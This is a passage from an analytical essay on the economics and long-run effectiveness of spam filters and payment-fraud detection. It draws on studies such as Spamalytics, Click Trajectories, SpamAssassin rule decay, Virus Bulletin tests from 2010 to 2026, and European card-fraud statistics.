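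Even where these conditions hold, the theorem gives only limited support to the claim that filters hold steady. If attackers keep changing tactics, the best fixed plan may be a bad one, and a defender who does nearly as well still does badly. Barth and colleagues say that similar results hold against a planner who can revise the plan a fixed number of times, which helps somewhat. More importantly, no attack in the model fails. Defence only makes attacks more expensive, so the theorem doesn't show whether a catch rate will stay level. It does rebut the claim that defenders must lose because they always move second.

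### What a steady rate costs

The main objection is that defenders may be holding the error rate steady only by working harder every year. Greg Olsen of the email company Sendmail pointed out in InformationWeek's *Our Take* that growth in spam adds to the problem. When spam doubles, the defender has to halve the miss rate to keep the inbox as clean as before.

Many cost figures measure the harm spam does rather than the cost of filtering it. In 2007, Communications of the ACM cited a Reuters report that spam cost firms up to $1,000 a year per employee, but that figure covers lost work and higher computing bills, and doesn't separate out spending on filters. The Hotmail figures are more useful here, although they count people rather than money. The number of people labelling mail rose from 20 for a single filter to more than 100,000 volunteers a day, which supports the objection.

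But Hotmail had hundreds of millions of users, so fewer than one in a thousand had to label a message on any given day. Newer learning algorithms could also halve the spam that got past the older kind, according to Goodman and colleagues. Spammers were working harder too, putting more and more tricks into each message. A large provider can therefore put much more effort into its filter while the burden on each user stays small. An organisation that runs its own filter for a few hundred people has far fewer reports to learn from and far fewer people to share the work.

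## The case that costs decide where attacks settle

Attackers have costs too. A spammer, for example, has to pay to find addresses, send the messages and keep a shop running. People who start from these costs expect attacks to settle at the level where one more would no longer be profitable, with neither side winning. That level moves when the cost of an attack or the reward for it changes.

For spam, the sum is short:

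profit per message = delivery rate × response rate × margin − sending cost

The delivery rate is the share of sent messages that arrive, the response rate is the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, and the margin is what the spammer keeps from each sale. A filter mainly lowers the delivery rate. Defenders can also target the other three terms.

### What a spam message earns

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured most of this sum from inside a working spam operation. The Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent its orders through relay machines. The researchers let Storm turn some of their own computers into relays, then changed the links in the spam orders that passed through so that they led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button led to an error page. The researchers counted each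 attempt to check out as a sale, although they couldn't confirm that the visitor would have paid.

In 26 days, the botnet sent about 348 million pharmacy messages through these relays. Mail servers accepted an estimated 23.8% of them, or 82.7 million. The messages led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales worth $2,731.88, which is one sale for every 12.4 million messages sent.

Spammers of this kind usually work on commission, and Kanich and colleagues assumed that the spammer kept half of the revenue, or about $48.78 per sale. They put the going rate for sending spam at just under $80 per million messages. For a million messages, the sum is therefore:

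1,000,000 × 0.238 × (28 / 82,700,000) × $48.78 − $80 = $3.93 − $80 ≈ −$76

The relays that Kanich and colleagues studied carried about 1.5% of the Storm botnet's traffic. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the campaign would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year, half of it for the spammer. A spammer who paid the going rate for sending would still have lost money unless that rate fell to about a twentieth. Since Storm kept sending, Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners were running the campaign themselves and that their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers.

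Nobody outside the operation knows what it cost Storm's owners to send a message. Suppose it was $1 per million messages. The table shows what happens if a better filter lets through a tenth as many messages, or if sending becomes ten times cheaper.

| Filter | Sending cost per million | Earnings per million | Profit per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | $80 (going rate) | $3.93 | −$76.07 |
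| As measured | $8 | $3.93 | −$4.07 |
| As measured | $1 (assumed) | $3.93 | $2.93 |
| Ten times better | $1 | $0.39 | −$0.61 |
| Ten times better | $0.10 | $0.39 | $0.29 |

The better filter turns Storm's assumed profit into a loss. If sending then becomes ten times cheaper, spam becomes profitable again, but the spammer has to send ten times as many messages to make the same money.

These figures are rough. With only 28 sales, chance could have produced from about 19 to 40, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rate to other campaigns. The delivery rate also counts messages that a mail server accepted and then put in a spam folder. In the researchers' test accounts, Hotmail let none of the pharmacy spam into the inbox and Gmail let in about 7 messages per 100,000, while many small domains seemed to have no effective protection. Most of the buyers probably had poorly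 filtered mail. If so, making Gmail's filter ten times better would barely affect the spammer's income, while the same improvement at the small domains could end the campaign.

### Better filters and emptier inboxes

The calculation so far leaves out competition among spammers. In *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, Plice, Pavlov and Melville compare spammers to fishing boats that share the same waters, where the catch is recipients' limited attention. Each spammer keeps the profit from an extra message, but the clutter it adds hurts all of them. Almost anyone can start spamming, so newcomers keep joining until the average spammer earns only enough to cover costs.

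A filter blocks messages from all spammers at once, so the messages that get through face less competition. Plice and colleagues argue that this makes each delivered message more valuable, draws in more spammers and increases the total amount of spam sent.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a recipient gives spam 100 seconds a day, and it takes 1 second to notice a message and another 10 to read it. If 80 messages arrive, noticing them leaves time to read only 2, so each has a 2.5% chance of being read. Assume a 2.5% chance is just enough to cover the cost of sending. If a filter then blocks half the messages, the recipient notices 40 and has time to read 6, so the chance of being read rises to 7.5% across all 80 messages sent, including the blocked ones. Spammers then send more until the chance falls back to 2.5%, at about 133 messages. Total spam has risen by two thirds,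 and the inbox still gets about 67 messages, compared with 80 before the filter.

With a filter that passes only 10%, the total sent rises to 286 messages, of which 29 arrive. Once the filter passes less than 2.5%, a message loses money even if the recipient reads everything that arrives, and the spammers stop. So the effect depends on a crowded inbox. Plice and colleagues worry that no amount of spending on better filters will be enough, which follows only if sending is so cheap that no realistic filter would make spammers stop.

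Spam volumes fitted their prediction at first. They cite a December 2006 headline about spam doubling, and *How inbound traffic control improves spam filtering* (Simpson, 2008) also discusses volume rising while filters became more accurate. But the rise has a simpler explanation. Kanich and colleagues write that filters forced spammers to send more, and spammers would have to do that just to reach the same number of people, however crowded the inboxes were.

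Later spam volumes fit the fishing model less well. In *The Rising Tides of Spam*, a post on Cisco's blog, Schultz describes record volumes around 2010, then a steep fall that he attributes to new anti-spam technology and the shutdown of several botnets. After about five calm years, spam was rising again. Grooten (2015), in *The State of Spam in 2015*, also credits the shutdowns, and adds that botnet owners had found more harmful uses for their machines. Filters improved and total spam fell, which contradicts a simple reading of the fishing model. But losing a botnet also raises the cost of sending spam, so the fall doesn't show what better filters would have done alone.

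Plice and colleagues would rather spoil the information that spammers rely on. Mail providers could set up large numbers of fake accounts that accept spam and even reply to it, instead of letting spammers test public filters and blacklists for free. If half of the addresses on a list were fake, reaching each real person would cost twice as much, and the spammer would also have to pay to sort real customers from robots.

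### The price of a disguise

Even when a disguised message gets past a filter, the spammer loses something, because fewer people respond to a garbled pitch. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton include this loss in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker moves first, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had the filter do so. The attacker chooses how to change the hostile items, and the defender then trains the best filter against the changed items. An unchanged item that gets through earns the attacker 1, and each unit of change reduces that by *a*.

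At an equilibrium, a stricter filter would block too many legitimate items for the few extra hostile ones it caught, and more disguise would cost the attacker more than it brought in. Kantarcioglu and colleagues looked for such points in simulations with six measurements per item. The attacker's average earnings per hostile item were as follows:

| How bad a false positive is, compared with a miss | No disguise | Free disguise (a = 0) | a = 0.2 | a = 0.7 |
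|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Twice as bad | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| Ten times as bad | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

When disguise was free, attackers earned much more by using it, but even a modest cost removed nearly all of that gain. A stable outcome can still let many attacks through. In the bottom row, 61% of undisguised hostile items get through because the defender is so reluctant to block anything legitimate.

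Kantarcioglu and colleagues conclude that a defender should judge a measurement by how well it will work at equilibrium. Suppose one filter checks words and catches 99% of today's spam, while another checks sending addresses and catches 80%. If spammers can change their words for free but must pay for each new address, the second filter may soon work better. As a real example, they say that checking senders' addresses and stopping home computers from sending mail directly reduced spam's share of email in 2005. Their simulations don't test this choice, because all six measurements cost the same to change.

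The equilibrium also lasts only while the prices that produced it hold. For example, changing a sending address stopped being expensive once spammers could rent hijacked computers.

### Cutting off the payments

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) compared how spammers collect payment with the other parts of their business to find which was hardest to replace. From August to October 2010, the researchers gathered almost a billion links from spam, some from outside partners and some from botnet software they ran themselves. Their automated browsers covered the domains behind 98% of the links. They then picked out the sites that sold drugs, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software.

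These sites belonged to 45 affiliate programs and store brands. An affiliate program typically supplies the shop, arranges payment and delivery, and pays spammers a commission of 30% to 50%. The researchers tried to buy 120 items, using a new card number each time to trace which bank collected each payment. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases for which they got transaction data.

| What the business needs | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
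|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had sold almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | Hijacked computers at $5 to $200 per 1,000 |
| Bank accounts for card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks |

Closing a shop's bank account removes the profit from every message that leads to the shop, however the message got past a filter. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* reports that Levchenko and colleagues proposed having Western card-issuing banks refuse certain online payments to the banks that serve spammers. Defenders could update the list of those banks with a few test purchases, much faster than sellers could find new banks.

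The study measured how few banks there were but didn't test what would happen if they stopped cooperating. Sellers also switched banks more readily than one would expect from the 95% figure. When the researchers kept buying for another four months, they found that many programs had switched, mostly to banks already identified. Only one new bank appeared, but three of the largest drug programs, which accounted for more than half of the spam volume in the study, had moved to it. Some sellers also had spare accounts. In one case, a seller quickly retried a failed order through two other banks.

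*Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, followed the banking relationships of counterfeit drug and software sellers for two years. By then, brand owners were using test purchases to identify sellers' accounts and complaining to the card networks, which can fine a bank that fails to act. The security news site Krebs on Security reported in 2012 that accounts which had long served fraudulent sellers generally fell out of use within a month of a complaint. That is good evidence that the complaints closed accounts, but it doesn't show how much spam they prevented, since a seller with a spare account could carry on and others could switch to another payment method, as fraudsters do.

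According to McCoy (2016), sellers' payment processors then began to screen orders for investigators' test purchases, using ordinary anti-fraud tools and blacklists that they shared with one another. Payment pressure had therefore started another contest of evasion, but now the investigators had to get past the filters. The criminals faced the defender's usual problem of false positives, since they lost a sale whenever a real customer was turned away.

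### Attacks that don't pay and attackers who don't need them to

Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft used similar reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most possible attacks never happen. Someone who attacks millions of people has to earn more per person, on average, than the attack costs, and a few easy victims aren't enough. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, but an attacker doesn't know who they are, so he has to find out the names of everyone's dogs. If this opened one bank account in 1,000 and each yielded $500, the attacker would earn 50 cents per person, which is probably less than it costs to find out a dog's name.

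A disguise that works in the laboratory may likewise go unused, since a message in the Storm campaign earned about four millionths of a dollar. The same two researchers suspected that most people in underground markets, particularly spammers, don't make much money, but Levchenko and colleagues called that idea untested.

A filter that makes mass spam unprofitable can still leave an attack on one valuable target well worth trying. Suppose a forged payment request to a company's finance department would bring in $200,000 and has a 1% chance of getting past the filter and fooling someone. The attempt is worth $2,000 on average. A filter ten times better reduces that to $200, which is still enough to pay for a few hours of research and writing. Language models can make such messages cheaper to write. Even at $200, the message is worth about 50 million times as much as one of Storm's pharmacy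 advertisements.

Some attacks don't involve a sale. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to spread its own software. About one in 265,000 postcards led someone to run the researchers' harmless copy, compared with one sale per 12.4 million pharmacy messages. The postcards also involved no card payment that a bank could refuse. Kantarcioglu and colleagues mention terrorists among the adversaries that classifiers face, but their game requires a figure for what the attacker gains and loses. Someone who wants to spy, take revenge or cause damage still has limited time and money, so making attacks slower or more expensive may reduce the number of attempts. But a defender who doesn't know what success is worth to the attacker can't calculate how much time and money an attack must take before the attacker gives up.

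## Email: do old filters decay and do maintained ones hold?

If attackers make every filter less effective over time, even maintained spam filters should catch a smaller share of spam today than they did fifteen years ago. If maintenance prevents this, the share should have stayed level or risen, and only abandoned filters should have got worse. Email is a good place to check because researchers can run old filters on archived spam that goes back to 1998, and Virus Bulletin, a British company that tests security products, has compared commercial filters on live mail since at least 2009.

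### Old rules on new spam

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six releases of SpamAssassin, dated October 2002 to June 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam messages, dated 1998 to 2010. All the messages had arrived at spam traps, which are addresses that nobody uses for real mail. The researchers switched off the rules that look up outside blacklists because they couldn't always get old copies of those lists.

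Rules worked best around the time they were new. For five of the six releases, spam sent after the release date matched fewer and fewer of the rules the release had introduced. The sixth was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted. Version 3.2.0, from January 2007, matched the most rules of any release on more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007.

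That comparison doesn't give a catch rate, because a release that matches five rules on a message counts as better than one that matches four, even when both block the message. Version 3.2.0 was also at a disadvantage against the June 2009 release, whose developers had already seen the spam of 2007.

The paper has other figures that come closer. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases would have blocked them at the default threshold, and gave the share of each group that each release blocked. Weighting the groups by their size gives a rough catch rate for each release over the whole archive:

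| Release | Rules dropped | Rules added | Total rules | Share of the archive caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | – | – | 655 | 30% |
| July 2003 | 347 | 283 | 591 | 39% |
| June 2004 | 315 | 187 | 463 | 35% |
| June 2005 | 122 | 159 | 500 | 44% |
| January 2007 | 231 | 367 | 636 | 80% |
| June 2009 | 253 | 92 | 475 | 87% |

All the rates are lower than users would have seen, because the default threshold assumes that blacklists also add points. The differences between releases come largely from one kind of spam, which made up 36% of the archive and almost half of the spam arriving in 2010. The 2002 to 2004 releases caught at most 7% of it, the 2005 release caught 22%, and the two newest caught at least 99%. If this kind and the rest were each as easy to catch in 2010 as in other years, the 2002 release would have caught only about a fifth of that year's spam.

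An old release therefore does badly on new spam. But the archive contains no legitimate mail, so nobody knows how many real messages each release would have blocked, and the newer releases may have caught more spam partly by being stricter. The decay also doesn't prove that spammers were dodging SpamAssassin, since natural changes in spam would have made the old rules fit less well too.

The table is also weak evidence against the objection that defenders keep up with attackers only by working harder every year. Each release dropped between a quarter and just over half of the previous release's rules, so the upkeep was heavy. But the number of new rules didn't rise steadily, and the total number of rules shrank. Rule counts are only a rough measure of effort, because one rule can take far more work than another, and they leave out the word statistics and blacklists that SpamAssassin also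 used.

### Tricks that died out and tricks that stayed

If spammers react to filters, a trick should become rarer once a filter detects it. Pu and Webb studied this in 2006 on an earlier part of the same archive. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, Pu and Webb found both "extinction", in which spammers abandon a trick after some time, and "co-existence", in which they keep using it even though filters detect it.

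Disguising words with HTML was one of the spam tricks that died out. Its use peaked in 2003 and then slowly fell, which Pu and Webb attributed to filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against the trick in its June 2004 release, and took this as support for that explanation. But the decline had started at the end of 2003, about six months before that release, so something else must have started it, perhaps other companies' filters.

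Two other tricks declined more after SpamAssassin added rules for them. Faulty imitations of the identifier that Microsoft Outlook gives each email fell from 23% of spam messages to about 1%, and subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% to about 1%. Illegal characters in the subject line instead rose from 1% to 5%, and became rarer only after 2008.

Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten tricks that became more common after detection, and five concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving server. One of these rose from 2% of spam to 9%. Such traces are probably a by-product of sending through hijacked home computers, so removing them would mean giving up a very cheap way to send spam. By contrast, typing a subject line in lowercase costs nothing. If so, spammers dropped the habits they could change for free and accepted detection where change was expensive, as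 the argument from costs would predict.

These before-and-after figures exaggerate how many spam tricks filters eliminated. SpamAssassin's developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that had grown to at least a tenth of the total. Kinds of spam chosen when they are unusually common will often become less common afterwards, even if nobody filters them.

About 11% of the archive was spam that no release caught well. Most of it dated from before 2002, and Calais Guerra and colleagues think that an earlier version had detected it and that the developers removed the rules once this spam became rare. By 2010, it was slowly coming back. Some of the spam that the 2007 release had matched best was coming back too, and the researchers suspected that spammers had noticed the newer release was worse at detecting it. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammers did the same with words. Calais Guerra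 and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together.

### Training on old mail

SpamAssassin's developers wrote its rules by hand. A filter that learns from examples might age differently. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) measured how fast such a filter ages. ("Ham" is legitimate mail.) They used two people's mailboxes, one covering eight months and the other eleven, and always tested the filter on the most recent month. They trained it on one earlier month of mail at a time, starting with the month just before the test month and working backward.

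The error rate was the chance that the filter rated a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. In one mailbox, it was 0.02% when the training mail was fresh and between 0.1% and 0.2% when that mail was six or seven months old. In the other mailbox, it rose from 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, which is within the margin of error.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that the need for constant retraining was less absolute than people assumed. This can be reconciled with the large advantage that Goodman and colleagues reported for recent training mail, because an error rate that grows five- or tenfold is still small if it started at 0.02%. One mailbox's owner may hardly notice the increase, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users would.

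The experiment also showed a danger in retraining. Defenders can collect fresh spam from traps, but fresh legitimate mail is private and harder to get. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained their filter on new spam and older legitimate mail, it learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, because dates, server names and software versions in the headers revealed a message's age. The filter then caught almost all the spam, so a defender who looked only at the catch rate would have thought the retraining was a success. But in one mailbox its false positive rate rose sharply, even when the legitimate mail was only a month or two old. Removing those clues largely fixed the problem there. In the other mailbox, updating only the spam examples still increased the number of legitimate messages that the filter blocked.

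Headers stayed useful for detecting spam longer than body text did. A filter that used only the headers did almost as well as one that used the whole message, while a filter that used only the body did worst. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers kept rewriting their messages but went on sending them through the same networks of hijacked computers. The tricks that survived detection in the SpamAssassin study fit this explanation.

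The spammers in this experiment couldn't have been reacting to the filter, since it was a private research program. SpamAssassin is free to download, so any spammer can test a message against it before sending. That may be one reason its rules seem to have aged faster, but the two studies use different measures and cover very different lengths of time. The experiment used only two mailboxes and one type of classifier, and the researchers declined to generalise from it.

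### Sixteen years of commercial filters

Virus Bulletin sends the same live mail to many companies' filters at once and counts what each one blocks. The companies keep updating their products, so these are tests of maintained filters. *VBSpam comparative review* (Grooten, 2010) covers a test of 14 full products on about 250,000 messages over three weeks around Christmas 2009. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, June 2026) covers a May 2026 test of ten full products and a free one, Rspamd, on about 99,000 messages.

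Only two companies, Bitdefender and Fortinet, have products in both reports. The table shows their results, along with those of Rspamd and Coro, a newer product. Each cell gives the catch rate, then the false positive rate.

| Report | Bitdefender | Fortinet FortiMail | Coro | Rspamd (free version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 98.14%, 0.605% | 98.40%, 0.427% | not in test | not in test |
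| March 2026 | 99.979%, 0% | 99.892%, 0% | 92.759%, 0% | 75.199%, 0.47% |
| June 2026 | 99.982%, 0% | 99.950%, 0% | 99.925%, 0% | 68.013%, 3.31% |

Bitdefender missed about 1,860 of every 100,000 spam messages in the first test and 18 in the last. FortiMail's misses fell from 1,600 to 50 per 100,000. Both also stopped blocking legitimate messages, so neither company raised its catch rate by setting a stricter threshold. In the next round, which Răileanu and Luca published in September 2026, Bitdefender missed 6 per 100,000 and again blocked no legitimate messages.

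The whole field has improved, which matters because the two companies that stayed in business and kept entering the test might be unusually good. The median catch rate of the full products was about 99.0% in January 2010 and 99.96% in June 2026, so the typical product now misses about one twenty-fifth as much spam. The pass mark has also risen. A product now needs a score of at least 98, where the score is roughly its catch rate minus five times its false positive rate. Nine of the ten full products reached that in June 2026, but only one of the 14 in January 2010 would have.

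Individual products have at times performed poorly. Grooten (2015) noted in *VBSpam comparative review September 2015* that all the full products had passed for the first time since July 2014, so in every test in between, at least one of them had failed.

Coro had the most striking recent fall: Răileanu and Luca found that it missed over 7% of the spam in the March 2026 test. More than half of the misses came from MXMailData, a supplier of spam samples that provided only 9% of the messages. Coro caught 56% of MXMailData's spam, and 75% of the messages with links to phishing or malware sites. Three months later, it caught 99.99% of MXMailData's spam and 99.84% of the phishing. If a company receives 1,000 spam messages a day, the overall improvement would cut the number reaching the inbox from 72 to less than one.

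Virus Bulletin gave no cause for the fall or the recovery. A general improvement in spammers' methods is an unlikely cause, because six other products caught more than 99.7% of the same mail in the same two weeks. Coro's hourly catch rate also varied far more than theirs, perhaps because of an intermittent fault or a few large campaigns that only Coro handled badly. Somebody seems to have fixed the problem within one quarter, since Coro passed again in September, though without the higher award it had won in June.

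Rspamd's results suggest that filters don't look good only because spam has become easy to catch. In June, its free version missed almost a third of the spam that the leading products stopped, and it blocked 39 of 1,177 legitimate messages. The paid version caught 93% of the spam.

The gap doesn't show how much maintenance is worth, however, because Rspamd isn't a frozen filter, and its free version differs from the commercial products in its design, its settings and the outside data it can use. An organisation that tuned and trained it on its own mail would probably get better results than Virus Bulletin did with the basic set-up. To measure the value of maintenance, a tester would have to run two copies of one product on the same mail and stop updating one of them.

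### Reasons for caution about the test results

Products in the same test can be compared with each other, but comparing a product with itself sixteen years earlier is less reliable, because the spam has changed and the later spam may be easier or harder to catch. Grooten also warned from the start that a 98% catch rate in the test doesn't mean a customer will see 98%.

Much of the spam also comes from traps, which probably makes the results better than what users see. In January 2010, Grooten reported separate results for spam sent to Virus Bulletin's real addresses. Bitdefender caught 98.86% of the spam from Project Honey Pot, a network of spam traps, but only 90.94% of the spam sent to the real addresses. FortiMail caught 98.79% and 94.57%, and every other product in the test also did worse on the real addresses. Addresses in use may attract more carefully targeted spam than traps, which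 get whatever spammers send to everybody.

The 2026 tests take all their spam from three outside suppliers, so they have no figure comparable to that 90.94%. But the change of sources doesn't explain the whole improvement. On Project Honey Pot's mail alone, Bitdefender rose from 98.86% to 99.991% and FortiMail from 98.79% to 99.945%.

The false positive rates come from small samples. The June 2026 test included only 1,177 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.25% of legitimate mail would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many emails, so a result of zero shows only that the true rate is probably below about 0.25%. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day would have 25 of them wrongly blocked. Bitdefender and FortiMail had no false positives in June or among the 845 legitimate messages in the March test. Combining the two tests lowers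 the limit to about 0.15%, which is well below their 2010 rates.

Some of that improvement may come from a change in how Virus Bulletin counts false positives. In 2010, some of them were newsletters, which are hard to tell from spam. Virus Bulletin now counts newsletters separately and gives them less weight. Bitdefender and FortiMail blocked no newsletters in June 2026 either, but the test included only 53.

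Companies can also keep their results unpublished by taking part privately, as half of the products in each of the 2026 tests did. A company that expects to do badly can choose this option, so the published median is probably too high. Companies also know the dates in advance. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam test schedule* gives the starting day of each quarterly test (the next is 7 November 2026), and each of the spring tests lasted only about two weeks. Developers also learn from taking part. In 2010, Grooten mentioned one company that had changed its product after Virus Bulletin told it about its earlier mistakes.

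The largest mail providers publish even less data that outsiders can check. Google said in 2015 that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. These are Google's own figures, and they measure different things. If half of all incoming mail is spam, a catch rate of 99.9% leaves an inbox with about 0.1% spam, but if 80% is spam, the same catch rate leaves 0.4%. A claim of "more than 99.9%" can stay true while the filter gets much worse, since a filter whose catch rate fell from 99.99% to 99.91% would miss 90 of every 100,000 spam messages instead of 10.

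None of these weaknesses makes it likely that maintained filters have been getting worse at filtering ordinary spam. The tests could have hidden a decline only if the test mail became easier to filter faster than the filters got worse, and Rspamd's poor results are evidence against that. The tests don't record how many people or how much data each company needed to achieve the improvement.

### What gets through now

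Several of the messages that Virus Bulletin singled out in 2026 as hard to block came from senders that a filter has good reason to trust. In one case, an attacker sent a notice through Jira, a widely used system for handling support requests, saying that the recipient's Danish web address was about to be suspended. Jira's maker, Atlassian, sent the email, so it carried a valid DKIM signature, which proves which domain a message comes from. The attacker supplied only the text and the link. A filter that blocked all such notices would also block every genuine support ticket.

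Another message asked the recipient to process a purchase order. It came from a real business's Microsoft 365 account, which had probably been hijacked, and Microsoft's filter had rated it unlikely to be spam. The email was short and plain, and the attached Word file contained no malicious code, only a link to a phishing page on GitHub's web hosting service.

These attacks come close to the complete overlap with legitimate items that Sethi and Kantardzic described. The attacker still needs the recipient to do something, but can now put the part that reveals the attack several steps away from the email. A filter can follow the link, but attackers have prepared for that. In a German example from August 2026, a false payment reminder led to a page that collected details about the visitor's browser and time zone before sending anyone on. An automated scanner could easily have missed the link's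 final destination.

Some attacks are also too brief for retraining to help. On 12 February 2026, Răileanu and Luca saw fake dating messages inside a genuine newsletter from a French tourism institute, probably because someone had broken into the account or the template used to send it. The messages arrived for about five minutes. A defender who retrained ten times faster than Microsoft did in 2007 would still have needed about six minutes, longer than the campaign lasted.

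Sending spam through trusted services seems to be common well beyond a few chosen examples. VIPRE's *Attackers Favor Widely Trusted Platforms While Adapting to Detection Methods* (2026) reports that 33% of the commercial spam VIPRE processed in the first quarter came from hijacked accounts and 32% from free email services. VIPRE also says that attackers now register fewer new domains for phishing because scanners have become better at spotting them. VIPRE sells email security, and its figures describe all the spam it handled, not only the messages that got past its filters. But this change is what one would expect if checks on a sender's history work, because attackers who can no longer use new domains would switch to established ones that belong to others.

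Few of these messages get through. In June 2026, Bitdefender missed 7 of about 11,000 emails with links to phishing or malware sites. That 0.06% miss rate is still more than three times its rate for spam as a whole. The tests also can't include many attacks written for one person. A forged payment request to a particular company's finance department will not normally arrive at a spam trap, so a catch rate of 99.98% doesn't measure how often such requests get through.

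## Payment fraud: did detection reduce losses or move them?

Spam tests count messages, so they don't show whether a blocked attacker tried something else. Payment figures are more useful here because banks report the money stolen through cards, bank transfers and other kinds of payment side by side. If better defences only push criminals from one kind of payment to another, losses should fall in the first and rise in the second, and the total should barely change.

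### How a seller scores a payment

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by employees of the travel site Booking.com, describes how an online seller's fraud department works. A model scores each payment from data about the purchase and the customer's behaviour. A decision system combines the score with rules that human investigators wrote after earlier cases, then accepts the payment, blocks it, asks for more proof of identity or sends the payment to an investigator.

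The right threshold for blocking a payment depends on its amount. Suppose turning away a genuine customer costs the seller £20 and missing a fraud costs the whole payment. The seller should then block a £1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 2%, but a £20 payment only if it is above 50%. A criminal who makes many small payments therefore faces a more lenient filter than one who makes a few large ones.

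The model needs labelled examples, which arrive late and incomplete. A cardholder has to notice a strange payment and dispute it, and the card issuer then has to tell the seller, which can take weeks. Investigators supply labels sooner, but only for the cases they have time to examine.

Blocking a payment also hides whether it was fraudulent, since nobody disputes a payment that never went through. Suppose a seller receives 10,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent, and blocks 40 of those along with 20 genuine ones. Disputes will eventually reveal the 10 frauds that got through. Unless someone investigates the 60 blocked payments, the seller won't learn that a third of them were genuine. If a new model is trained only on accepted payments, its only examples of fraud will be the ones the old model missed. Tax and colleagues mention control groups as one remedy. The seller lets a few suspicious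 payments through at random to see what happens, and accepts that some will be fraudulent.

### Chip cards and the growth of online shopping

Banks usually express fraud in basis points of the value of all payments, where one basis point is a penny in every £100. The figure depends on how much fraud criminals attempt as well as how much of it the defences stop, so it doesn't measure the share of attempted fraud that is caught.

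The European Central Bank (ECB) compiled the longest European series from card networks' figures. Card fraud peaked at 4.8 basis points in 2008, according to Finextra's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly*, a copy of the ECB's press release. By 2021 it had fallen to 2.8 basis points, or €1.53 billion, which the ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023) describes as the lowest level since the series began.

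Chip cards explain part of that fall. A criminal could copy the magnetic stripe of an older card and make a working duplicate, but a chip produces a new code for each payment. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association UK Finance, attributes the decline in counterfeit cards since 2008 to chips. Losses from counterfeits fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and criminals mostly use them in countries that still accept the stripe. Across Europe, counterfeit card losses fell by 37% in 2020 and 42% in 2021, according to ECB figures that nocash.ro reprinted, though the pandemic also reduced travel and in-person shopping.

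A card's chip doesn't protect purchases on a website, where the buyer only types in the card details. By 2016, fraud on such remote purchases made up 70% of British card fraud losses, at £432 million. Losses from it were slightly lower in 2025, at £424 million, but the number of cases had more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Losses from lost and stolen cards and from identity theft rose by a combined £27 million, nearly as much as counterfeit losses fell. Total card losses fell slightly, from £618 million to £595 million.

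A shift to online shopping can raise the overall fraud rate even if criminals learn nothing new. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts 2024 card fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at 9.1 basis points for remote payments and 0.7 for payments in person. Remote payments grew from 22% of card spending in early 2022 to 28% in late 2024. With both fraud rates held at their 2024 levels, that shift alone would have raised the combined rate from about 2.5 to 3.0 basis points.

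The actual combined rate rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Shoppers moving online could account for that whole difference, so the increase alone doesn't show that criminals were beating the filters. The move online can't account for the months in between, when the rate reached 3.4. Tax and colleagues likewise warn that fraud models face drift from natural changes as well as from adversaries.

These figures come from payment firms rather than card networks, so they don't continue the ECB's older series. Successive editions of the newer report don't match either, and the EBA and ECB warn readers not to compare them. nocash.ro's *Payment fraud reported by the industry across the EEA amounted to €4.3bn* (2024) gives the 2024 edition's total for all payment fraud in 2022 as €4.3 billion. The next edition reports that fraud rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024 alone, yet its total for 2024, €4.2 billion, is slightly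 below the earlier edition's figure for 2022.

### A second proof of identity

The EU's strong customer authentication rule requires payers to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. The ECB reported that losses from remote card fraud fell by 12% in 2021, as sellers and banks across the market adopted the check. In 2024, card payments within the EEA that skipped the check had twice the fraud rate of those that went through it. For payments to sellers' banks outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, the rate without it was three times as high.

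That is good evidence, but it doesn't come from an experiment, and the payments that skip the check differ from the others in size, place and purpose. For bank transfers, the pattern reverses, and checked transfers have more fraud. The EBA and ECB say this is because banks tend to check the larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt ones go between a customer's own accounts or through secure company systems.

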